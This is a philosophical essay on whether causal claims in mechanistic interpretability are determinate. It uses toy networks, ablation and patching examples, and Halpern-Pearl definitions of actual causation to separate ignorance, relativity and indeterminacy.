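# Causal abstraction and whether causal explanations of neural networks are determinate

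## Neural networks as causal models, and what a determinate causal claim would be

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by examining their internal parts. Many of its findings are causal claims, for example that a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the space of a layer's activations causes a model to do something. An attention head is a small unit in a language model that carries information from earlier words to later ones, and an activation is the number that a unit takes on for a given input. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic", and the narrowest technical use requires a claim about causes. It is an open question whether such claims are true or false outright, or only relative to how researchers have divided up the network and what changes they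 have made to it.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) tests a claim roughly like "this attention head causes the model to answer yes" in an experiment on how a language model's first answer in a conversation steers its later ones. The researchers paired conversations that differed in whether the first answer was Yes or No, and ranked the attention heads by estimated influence. They then copied the outputs of the ten highest-ranked heads from the Yes conversation into the No conversation. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, those ten heads accounted for all of the steering effect or more (1.06 to 1.44 times it), while ten random heads never accounted for more than a tenth. In models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for only 0.28 to 0.40 of the effect.

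Do those heads cause the later answer? In the small models, copying them is enough to transfer the effect. But when the researchers knocked out the same heads, the steering turned negative instead of falling to zero, so the remaining heads had been steering in the opposite direction all along. These results also don't single out any one of the ten heads. Before anyone can say what would make the original claim true, they need to specify what the variables are, what counts as changing one, and what makes a variable a cause.

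### A network is a causal model with known equations

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Running the model forward means setting the inputs, which are the variables that depend on no others, and then computing the rest in order.

A causal model contains more information than which values occur together. In a simplified version of an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, one model has the equations Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y, and another has Y = 2X and Z = 7X. Both models give the same Y and Z for every X. For example, X = 1 gives Y = 2 and Z = 7. But if we hold Y at 0 while X stays at 1, Z drops to 1 in the first model and stays at 7 in the second. The models differ on whether Y causes Z, and we can't detect this difference by watching them run undisturbed.

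A trained network fully fits the definition of a causal model. Its activations are the variables, and training has fixed the function that computes each one, typically a weighted sum followed by a simple non-linear step. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, therefore treat a model's computation graph as, by definition, its full causal graph. Researchers who study weather, brains or economies hope to end up with equations like these, which are known from the start for a neural network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a deep learning model, but they object that facts in that form don't help a human understand the model's behaviour.

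### Interventions, ablations and interchange interventions

An intervention fixes a variable's value, or replaces its function, while the rest of the model runs as before. Interpretability researchers mostly use two kinds. An ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, gives a component the activation it would have on another input. A component here is any part of a network to which someone attributes an effect, such as a neuron, attention head, layer, direction or subspace.

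A network small enough to check by hand shows how these differ. It has one input x, two hidden units and an output y:

h₁ = 2x  
h₂ = max(0, x − 1)  
y = h₁ + h₂ − 5

Say the network answers "yes" when y is above zero and "no" otherwise. On input 1 it computes h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and y = −3, which is a no. On input 3 it computes h₁ = 6, h₂ = 2 and y = 3, which is a yes. Now intervene on the run with input 3:

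| Intervention on the run with x = 3 | h₁ | h₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Ablate h₁ to zero | 0 | 2 | −3 | no |
| Ablate h₁ to its average over inputs 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Interchange: h₁ as on input 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | no |
| Interchange: h₂ as on input 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | yes |

Two standard ways of "removing" h₁ give opposite answers, and this problem is not limited to toy examples. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement value significantly affects which components researchers identify as influential, and that the common choices (another input's value, a constant, added noise) are conceptually distinct.

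*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) identifies a specific reason why ablation and interchange can give different results. If copying in an activation from another input flips the answer, either the old activation was supporting the original answer or the new one introduced its own influence. Interchange alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers added a form of ablation that can only remove influence.

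*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traces how a language model chooses between options associated with pain and pleasure, reports one attention head on which the two operations disagree. Swapping in head 3's output from another run moved the decision margin by 0.063, but ablating the head did not change the margin. The effect is tiny against a baseline margin of 1.25, and all the shifts in that analysis appear to be multiples of one sixteenth, so they may reflect rounding in the model's arithmetic. The result is more an illustration of how the operations could disagree than solid evidence about head 3.

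### What makes a variable a cause

Interventionism, developed mainly by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, is the account of causation that best fits this practice. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt Woodward's view that explaining an outcome means identifying what made a difference to it, and so answering questions about what would have happened had things been different.

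"Some intervention" needs care, because a clumsy change to X might reach Y by another road. If a doctor hands out a useless pill and the patients recover because they expected to, then changing who takes the pill does change who recovers, yet the pill does nothing. Woodward therefore requires four things of an intervention on X with respect to Y, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out:

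1. The intervention alone determines X, cutting X off from its usual causes.
2. It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by such a route causes the intervention.
4. It leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except those that lie on the path through X.

Meeting these conditions in medicine takes a well-designed trial. Meeting them in a neural network takes almost no effort, at least for variables that are nodes of the computation graph, because the experimenter can overwrite one number and the program recomputes everything that depends on it.

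In circumstances B, the size of the effect on Y of X being x rather than x′ is then the value Y takes when an intervention sets X to x, minus the value it takes when an intervention sets X to x′. On input 3, the effect on y of h₁ being 6 rather than 2 is 3 − (−1) = 4, and the effect of its being 6 rather than 4 is 3 − 1 = 2. The definition requires two values of the cause and the circumstances, but the claim "h₁ causes the yes" leaves out the second value and the circumstances.

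"Cause" also has more than one sense in the interventionist account. Suppose Z = 2X and Y = Z − 2X. Changing X never changes Y, because its effects along the two paths cancel, so X is not a total cause of Y. But changing X while holding Z fixed does change Y, so X is a direct cause. An attention head can be related to an output in the same way, since later heads can read what it writes and counteract its effect.

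On input 1 the unit h₂ is off, with value 0. An interventionist can count this as a cause of the no, since raising h₂ to 4 would produce a yes. Other theories require a cause to pass energy or some other physical quantity to its effect, so they do not admit absences as causes. But in practice, interpretability researchers identify causes by changing parts of a model and seeing what happens. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls some heads "gate heads" because changing their outputs changes whether the model reports a position in its input. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a similar test to look for heads that carry a user's opinion. If a head's output shifts the model towards the user's answer, patching that output should bring the original answer back.

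Under interventionism, causation does not depend on what people do or care about. The definition of an intervention makes no reference to human beings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such causal claims can be true in a world without them. Likewise, the equations determine that changing h₁ between two stated values makes a difference of 4, whether or not anyone asks about it.

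### Levels of description

A level of description is how finely someone divides a system into variables. A small network adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard can be described at three or more levels. It takes four binary inputs, grouped into two pairs, and outputs whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the values within each pair are equal, or if the values within each pair differ. For example, (1, 1) and (0, 0) are alike, but (1, 1) and (0, 1) are not.

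The most detailed description has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). The sum of the first two units is p, and the sum of the last two is q. The second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times the other two, and replaces any negative result with zero. An output of zero means "alike". On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first hidden layer's values are (0, 0, 0, 1), the second's are (0, 1, 0, 1), and the output is 0.01, so the network correctly classifies the input as "not alike".

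One could instead treat each layer as a single variable whose value is a list of numbers. The causal model then has four variables in a row, from input to output.

One could also describe the steps of an algorithm that checks whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether those two results agree. The neuroscientist David Marr called this the algorithmic level, and interpretability researchers usually hope to reach it.

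Each description gives a different explanation of why the network answered "not alike" on that input. One is that the fourth unit of the first hidden layer was 1, and setting it to 0 would have changed the answer. Another is that the first hidden layer was in state (0, 0, 0, 1), and giving it the state it has on (1, 1, 0, 0) would have changed the answer. The third is that the second pair did not match, and the answer would have changed if that step had returned "match". All three explanations pass the interventionist test. The theory of causal abstraction deals with when a simpler description counts as true of the detailed one.

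A real language model has far more parts to choose from, including neurons, heads, layers, and every possible grouping of them. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, not counting directions that combine several neurons.

Fixing the level still leaves a choice of variables, and whether a change affects one variable or two depends on that choice. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 only if both of its binary inputs are 1. Its middle layer holds two numbers that encode the inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so the inputs (1, 1) appear there as about 1.28 and 0.60. Rotating the axes back gives 1 and 1, one number per input. Each description can be computed exactly from the other. Setting the first tilted number to zero changes only one variable in the tilted coordinates, but in the straightened coordinates it changes both, to about −0.20 and 0.56, values that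 no input would produce.

### Three ways to lack a single answer

A causal claim is determinate if the question it answers has one correct answer that does not depend on the describer's choices. A claim can seem to fall short of this because we don't know the answer (ignorance), because the answer depends on those choices (relativity), or because there is no single correct answer even once the choices are fixed (indeterminacy). Arguments about interpretability go wrong when they confuse these.

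The familiar kind of uncertainty about a causal claim is ignorance, where an answer exists but nobody has found it. Suppose researchers find that patching some set of heads changes a behaviour, and they call that set "the mechanism". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that the experiment shows only that the set is sufficient to shift the behaviour. Other sets may also be sufficient, and the behaviour may persist without this one. More experiments could settle both points. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as asserting more than their evidence supported.

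Lin and Liu (2026) make a related criticism in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that a good test score does not show that the proposed mechanism, rather than something correlated with it, is the cause. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating the assumptions under which its causal claim would follow. They report the same for another thirty papers, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts for those, so that result shows little about the full texts.

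A relative causal claim, by contrast, has a determinate truth value only once someone specifies what it leaves out. This may be the level, the choice of variables, the contrast (6 rather than what?), the range of inputs, or the sense of "cause". Joshi and colleagues argue that the question "What does this head do?" has no definite target as it stands. In their worked example, "This layer causes refusal" might mean that the layer's activations predict when the model declines a request, that changing them alters how often it declines, or that a different activation would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt. Each reading needs its own evidence, and the second concerns the model's behaviour in general, while the third concerns a single output.

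A causal claim would be indeterminate if nothing settled whether it was true, even after we had specified the level, the variables, the contrast, the inputs and the sense of "cause". Claims of the form "setting h₁ to 2 on input 3 gives a no" can't be indeterminate, because arithmetic settles them. More ambitious claims could be, such as the claim that a network solves its task by one algorithm and not another. If two algorithms matched the network under every intervention that anyone would accept as legitimate, there might be no further fact about which one it runs.

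Researchers can mistake relativity for ignorance. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler "features", yield more and finer features or fewer and coarser ones depending on the experimenter's settings. Many in the field take this as a sign that the true set of features is still undiscovered. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists don't treat organs, cells and molecules as rival candidates for the real mechanism. If networks are similar, the features vary because they are relative to the chosen level of detail, and a better autoencoder won't remove the variation.

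*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classifies many of the field's documented problems as non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation. That label covers all three cases. In one of the paper's examples, allowing interventions on single components restores a unique answer, so the ambiguity came from restricting which interventions were allowed. Non-identifiability is a candidate for indeterminacy only if it remains after every admissible intervention is included.

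### Why knowing every equation is not enough

Geiger, Harding and Icard begin with a thought experiment that asks whether scientists who could record and alter every detail of a working brain would then be able to explain thought. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that most of the work would still lie ahead. Researchers can already record and alter every detail of a neural network, limited only by computing resources.

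Full access to a network does let researchers find out what happens under any stated intervention, because they can make the intervention and run the network. There may be far too many interventions to try them all, but researchers need only enough computing time to find the result of any one of them.

Full access to a network does not remove the relativity of causal claims. The toy network's three equations describe it completely, but they don't settle whether h₁ causes the yes on input 3. They imply that h₁ being 6 rather than 2 makes the difference between yes and no, and that its being 6 rather than 4 does not. Both statements are true, so someone still has to specify which contrast the claim is about. Full access would not remove indeterminacy either, if there is any. Rival explanations that match a network under every admissible intervention already agree with everything the equations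 imply about those interventions, so the equations give no basis for choosing between them.

If the nodes of the computation graph are the network's real variables and anything else is redescription, then the architecture rules out the tilted axes. It still does not settle the contrast or the range of inputs, which the toy example leaves open even though nobody disputes what its nodes are. This view of the variables also needs an argument, because it asserts that one model is the right one for judging what causes what. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* treats what makes an interpreted causal model apt for that purpose as a philosophical question in its own right, and a list of equations does not contain the answer.

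## Claims about one output and claims about behaviour in general

"Smoking causes cancer" is a claim about people in general, while "this patient's smoking caused her cancer" is a claim about a single event. Causal claims about neural networks divide in the same way. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". "This attention head caused the model to answer Mary here" is a single-instance causal claim, about one output on one input. "This head causes the model to name the recipient" is a general causal claim, about a kind of behaviour across many inputs. Philosophers call the first kind token (or actual) causation and the second type causation. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, note that people who ask for an explanation usually want the single-case answer, as when a patient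 with cancer wants to know what caused that cancer.

A claim about what causes something in general and a claim about what caused it in one case don't imply each other. Smoking causes cancer in general, but one smoker's tumour may have come from asbestos. Seat belts generally prevent deaths, but one may cause a death by trapping a driver in a burning car. Gebharter and Hüttemann (2023), in *Causal Bayes Nets and Token‑Causation*, point out that a general model of smoking predicts how often people with given habits develop cancer, and how that rate would change if those habits changed. It doesn't settle whether any particular smoker fell ill because of smoking.

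### An average of zero can hide an effect on every prompt

A language model gives each candidate next word a score, called a logit, and the word with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. Suppose researchers ablate one component on 100 prompts to measure its effect on the correct answer's logit. They find that the component raised the logit by 2 on 50 prompts and lowered it by 2 on the other 50. Its average effect is (50 × 2 − 50 × 2) / 100 = 0, even though it affected the logit on every prompt.

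The average of zero also depends on the mix of prompts and the method of averaging. With 70 prompts where the component helps and 30 where it harms, the average would be 0.8. Averaging the absolute values would give 2 for any mix. A change in the logit also need not change the answer. If "Mary" leads its nearest rival by 3 on a prompt where the component adds 2, ablating the component may leave a lead of 1, and the model still answers "Mary".

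This kind of cancellation can affect real results. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers score every connection in the network on each prompt, average the scores, and then keep the connections whose averages are largest in absolute value. A connection with an effect of +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half would score zero and be left out of the circuit, the subgraph that is supposed to be responsible for the behaviour.

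*Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools results over several phrasings of one fact and discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings. It then combines each remaining feature's scores in two ways. The "breadth" formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, while the "peak" formula averages the squares and takes the square root. A feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings has the same ordinary average as one that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the other three. Breadth gives them 1 and 0.25, and peak gives them 1 and 2. Which feature ranks higher therefore depends on whether "matters for this fact" means mattering on many phrasings or mattering a lot on some phrasing.

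Gebharter and Hüttemann define an even weaker kind of general claim, on which one variable is a general cause of another if some value of the first causes some value of the second in at least one possible case. A single instance then implies a general claim, so the component with the zero average qualifies. But almost any part of a network would also qualify, since it would only have to affect the output on one conceivable input. Interpretability researchers usually mean something stronger, and that stronger claim has no definite truth value until they state which prompts it covers and how to combine them.

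### Which kind of claim is more basic

Some philosophers start from general causal relationships and try to work out what they imply about single cases, using background information. Gebharter and Hüttemann argue that general structure instead depends on single cases and is what remains after abstracting from them. They first go through all the possible cases of some kind and list, for each variable, every other variable that causes it in at least one case. They then use how often values occur together across those cases to identify the variable's direct causes, which are the smallest set of listed causes that makes the others statistically irrelevant.

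Abstracting from single cases to a general model loses information. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a vase, and Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it. Theories of single-instance causation differ on what caused the vase to break. On a theory that requires a physical process linking cause to effect, only Suzy's throw is a cause. On a simple counterfactual theory, neither throw is, because the vase would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Yet when all the possible throwing cases are included, both theories lead to the same general model, in which the vase breaks if at least one person throws. That model is also true when Billy's stone arrives first, so one cannot tell from it whose stone broke the vase. One could add variables for the timing, but Gebharter and Hüttemann reply that this restores the details that the abstraction removed.

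Gebharter and Hüttemann also have to assume that when a variable makes a difference in single cases, at least some of the dependence remains once the other causes are held fixed. If the differences cancel in the overall frequencies, the second step produces no arrow, and the general model misrepresents the cases it came from. The zero-average component makes this assumption harder to defend.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026), in *From Type to Token*, also treat the single case as basic. They define the effect of a treatment on an individual as the outcome the individual would have with it minus the outcome they would have without it. A population average then summarises these differences. They report an opposing argument by Baetu (2025) that our knowledge of single cases depends on contrasts between populations. They accept this as a point about knowledge but deny that it makes the population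 part of the causal fact.

Baetu's point is hard to avoid in medicine, because no one can give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. Researchers can do the equivalent with a network by running the same prompt twice, once with a component intact and once with it ablated, and taking the difference between the outputs. They measure the single-instance effects first and calculate the average from them.

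Only some general facts about a network are secondary to the effects of interventions in single instances. Delbianco and colleagues observe that the equations of a causal model are general, since the same function applies to every individual. A network's weights are general in this sense, and together with a prompt they determine each of those effects. Generalisations about behaviour, such as "this head causes the model to name the recipient", are the secondary ones, and most published claims about circuits are of this kind.

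### Whether one cause can contribute more than another

Philosophers dispute whether single-instance causation comes in degrees, as it seems to when one component raises a logit by 2 and another raises it by 0.5. Ranking components by how much each one caused a given output assumes that it does. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg defend the view that causation comes in degrees against Sartorio (2020) and Baron and colleagues (2025). All of them agree that it seems to in some cases, such as when one company emits 80% of the pollution in a river, another emits 20%, and the bigger polluter seems to be more of a cause of the damage.

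Sartorio bases the objection on two shootings. In one, two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. In the other, both bullets are needed to kill. Each bullet contributes more in the second case if a cause's degree is how close it comes to being necessary, but more in the first if its degree is how close it comes to being sufficient. Sartorio sees no general way to settle which measure is right, and Baron and colleagues argue that no measure is privileged.

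The same conflict arises in a network. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the margin by which "yes" beats "no", and the rest of the network contributes −2. The margin is 4, and either head alone would be enough for a yes. If the rest contributes −4 instead, the margin is 2, and removing either head produces a no. Each head contributes 3 to the margin in both networks, but it is more sufficient in the first and more necessary in the second.

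Illari and colleagues accept that the measures conflict but don't think this matters, because degrees of causation can be useful without being unique. Much of their evidence comes from psychology. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues (2022), some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause, so a low rating doesn't merely express doubt. People's ratings also vary in regular ways. If winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause because it was less likely.

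This is good evidence about how people think, and Illari and colleagues explicitly take no position on the metaphysics. For networks, their conclusion means that how much a head contributed depends on the measure. Each measure gives an exact number for each head, so "which head contributed more?" has an answer once someone names the measure.

### Pearl's three rungs

Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from Pearl to sort causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their three readings of "This layer causes refusal" fall on one rung each. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.)

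| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do this layer's activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read off this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will hold for new jailbreaks |
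| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have produced a refusal? | That change would have produced a refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. For example, the zero average is evidence on the intervention rung, and it does not indicate what the component did on any one prompt.

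More controversially, Joshi and colleagues hold that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are intervention claims worded as counterfactuals. Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: infer the hidden background conditions from what happened, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those conditions held fixed. They argue that activation patching performs the second step but lacks the causal model needed for the other two.

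This seems too strict for claims about a network's own activations. The prompt and the weights fix every activation, so there are no hidden conditions to infer, and rerunning the prompt with one activation replaced gives the exact counterfactual output. (If the model's output is sampled at random, the experimenter must also reuse the same random draw.) One of the open questions that Joshi and colleagues themselves list is when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

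Their warning applies more strongly to claims about concepts. Suppose researchers take a layer-5 activation from a prompt about the Colosseum, insert it into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the model answers "Rome" instead of "Paris". They have learned how inserting that activation affects that run, but not that layer 5 encodes location, because no one has supplied a causal model in which location is a variable.

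### Methods for one prompt and methods for many

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, support claims about a single prompt. Each graph traces paths from the words of the prompt, through learned features, to the logit of the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how researchers build these graphs. They replace parts of the network with a substitute built from more interpretable features and freeze the attention, so that each head keeps the attention pattern it had on that prompt. The remaining computation is linear, so the contributions of different features add up.

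Each graph applies to only one prompt, because a new prompt changes the attention patterns. Since those patterns are frozen, the graph can't show why a head attended where it did. The graph also describes the substitute model, so supporting a claim about the original network requires intervening on that network. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) compares graphs across slightly altered prompts, which is a step towards general claims. It separates "core" nodes, whose activations stay stable, from nodes that vary with the wording.

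Averaged scores support general claims, and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) gives an example. A clean prompt contains pairs of opposites (hot and cold, big and small), and the model must give the opposite of "clean". A corrupted prompt breaks the pattern by pairing "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". Researchers average a head's output over clean prompts, insert the result into the run on the corrupted prompt, and record how much the probability of "dirty" rises. This increase is the head's effect on one prompt, and averaging it over many prompts and datasets gives the head's general score. Even the effect on one prompt is partly general, because the inserted activation is an average that may not match any actual run.

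According to Wu and colleagues, early circuit research often examined single prompts, and researchers moved to averages across prompts because single prompts revealed little about how a model handles a task as a whole. Averages also have limits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that patching results always depend on a particular distribution of prompts and do not show how the model behaves outside it.

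### How much circuits differ between prompts

If a model handled every prompt for a task in the same way, one circuit would support both kinds of claim, and the distinction would matter little in practice. Several studies from 2026 measured how similarly models handle different prompts for the same task.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models. They measured how much of a typical example's circuit consisted of parts that appear in at least half of the circuits for that task. For attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers), the median was 88.6% with one scoring method and 78.4% with another. For single neurons, it was about 4%. Whether a model appears to use the same parts across examples of a task therefore depends on the level of description.

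The high figures are weak evidence that the circuits are specific to their tasks. With the scoring method that gave 88.6%, knocking out the circuit for one task reduced performance on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out the circuits for other tasks. Much of the consistency comes from large MLP blocks that appear in the circuits regardless of the task.

The circuit found for a behaviour can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Wu and colleagues traced circuits for 1,000 prompts testing whether GPT-2 small, an early language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. The prompts came from several sentence templates, and the circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

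Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* how averaging can conceal such differences. They mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, and extracted a single circuit from the mix. They scored circuits by faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than having no circuit. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit extracted from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit can therefore score well on a dataset even if it merges two mechanisms.

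They then looked for the same thing within single tasks, by varying the wording, complexity or subject matter. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each variant's circuit work on the other. Transfer worked in one direction in 86 pairs and in neither direction in 7. Those 7 are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, since one-way transfer could also mean that one circuit contains the other. The result therefore shows that a single circuit often fails to cover a task, but that wholly distinct mechanisms within a task are rarer.

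Other evidence suggests that different prompts can share a mechanism. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that give instructions for it. "Lexical task heads" are attention heads that carry a representation of the task. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both styles of prompt, and these shared heads produced the same outputs.

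These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a circuit's components from the signals that pass between them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced one circuit per prompt for sentences like the one about Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two clusters, according to whether the sentence names the recipient first or second. One head in layer 9 helps to move the recipient's name to the output in both clusters, but it uses different cues to find the name. When the recipient comes second, four other heads mark the name with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". That signal would pick out the wrong person when the recipient comes first, so the head then relies on more generic cues. Franco and colleagues call the language model's labels suggestive.

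On this evidence, "this head moves the recipient's name to the output" holds for both kinds of sentence, while "this head finds the recipient by looking for the second name" holds for only one. In another small model, Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more, smaller clusters that followed the surface wording. So researchers have to work out the right range for a general claim separately for each model.

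Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups by their pattern of scores and finding one circuit per group. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be phrased in unlimited ways. Which view is right depends on whether new phrasings keep bringing in new mechanisms or fall into groups already known. Franco and colleagues found two clean clusters in GPT-2 small, which favours grouping, but they used only 15 surface templates, too few to show where the number of groups would level off.

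### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

According to Rai and colleagues, the usual workflow assumes, without testing, that one mechanism handles every example in the dataset. The audits by Lin and Liu suggest how such an assumption can go unnoticed, since none of the papers they covered had a section on identification assumptions. Of the ten papers in the main audit, six discussed some of their assumptions in passing and four stated none. None included a test that could have shown its causal claim to be false, though three reported a partial check. Five offered a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and another three did so in part. The remaining two, which did distinguish them, were written mainly to criticise existing methods.

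Lin and Liu chose those ten papers deliberately rather than at random, and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. In the audit of thirty papers, two coders often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions. The number of papers that substituted a score for an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how the disagreements were resolved.

Lin and Liu also list what a claim based on activation patching has to assume: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate dormant ones, and that the measured quantity captures the behaviour of interest. A general claim must also assume that the network handles all the prompts in the same way, which their list doesn't state separately. Unlike the assumption about dormant pathways, this one can be checked with existing data, by looking at the effects on each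 prompt before averaging them.

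## What caused this output: redundant components, backups and chains

The simplest way to find out whether a component caused an output is to remove it and see whether the output goes away. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this practice to the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's test, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. When both events did occur, only the second condition matters. Lawyers call that condition the "but-for" test, and an ablation applies it to a network.

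### Two networks in which neither component passes

Suppose two components, A and B, can each write 0 or 1, and the model answers yes if their sum is at least 1. If both write 1 on some input, ablating either one leaves a sum of 1, so the model still answers yes. Ablating both changes the answer to no. This is called overdetermination, where two causes are present and each would have been enough alone. Neither component passes Lewis's test, but it would be odd to conclude that nothing caused the yes.

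Now suppose B is a backup for A, with these equations:

B = 1 − A  
Y = max(A, B)

The model answers yes if Y is 1. On this input A = 1, B = 0 and Y = 1. Ablating A switches B on, so Y stays at 1. Ablating B changes nothing, because B is already 0. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. Most people would say that A caused the yes and B did not, but Lewis's test gives a negative result for both.

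What we lack is a rule that takes us from the results of interventions to a verdict about causes.

### Halpern's definition, clause by clause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed such a rule in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. On the modified definition, a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and on a given input, if:

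1. X really has the values x, and the outcome really occurs.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values makes the outcome disappear.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so any single component that passes Lewis's test is a cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

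In the backup network, if we set A to 0 and hold B at its actual value of 0, then Y = 0, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because setting it to 1 leaves Y at 1 whatever we hold fixed. In a real network, this test means ablating one component while freezing another at the activation it had on the undisturbed run.

In the redundant network, if B keeps its actual value of 1, the model answers yes whatever the value of A. A is therefore not a cause on its own, and neither is B. Setting both to 0 changes the answer to no, so the pair is a cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause".

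The original 2001 definition gives a different result for the same equations because it also allows W to take values that it did not actually have. If we set B to 0, the answer depends on A, so A is a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is B. To avoid making almost everything a cause, the definition adds a sufficiency condition. With X at its actual value and W at its altered values, the outcome must still occur, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The 2005 update also requires this to hold when we alter only some of the variables in W.

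The definitions differ more when there is more redundancy. Suppose ten heads each write 1, each could have written 0, and the model answers yes if the total is at least 3. On the original definition, each head is a cause. On the modified definition, eight heads have to change before the answer does, so each of the 45 sets of eight heads is a cause, and no head is a cause by itself.

These verdicts also depend on which values a component could have taken. If A in the redundant network could write −1, setting it to −1 would bring the sum to 0, and A would pass even Lewis's test. Halpern gives an example in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. On the modified definition, only the bigger polluter is a cause. On the original definition, the smaller one is a cause too, but only if the bigger one could have dumped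 some intermediate amount, such as 50. Activations can usually take intermediate values, so whoever analyzes a network has to decide which of them count.

Halpern admits to knowing no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and aims to show only that the modified definition is useful. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, goes further and argues that there are at least three legitimate concepts. They differ in what we may do to the other variables while testing a component:

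| Fischer's concept | Other variables during the test | Is A a cause in the redundant network? | Is A a cause in the backup network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cause | Respond as usual | No | No |
| Path-changing cause | May be held at their actual values | No | Yes |
| Contributing cause | May also be set to other values | Yes | Yes |

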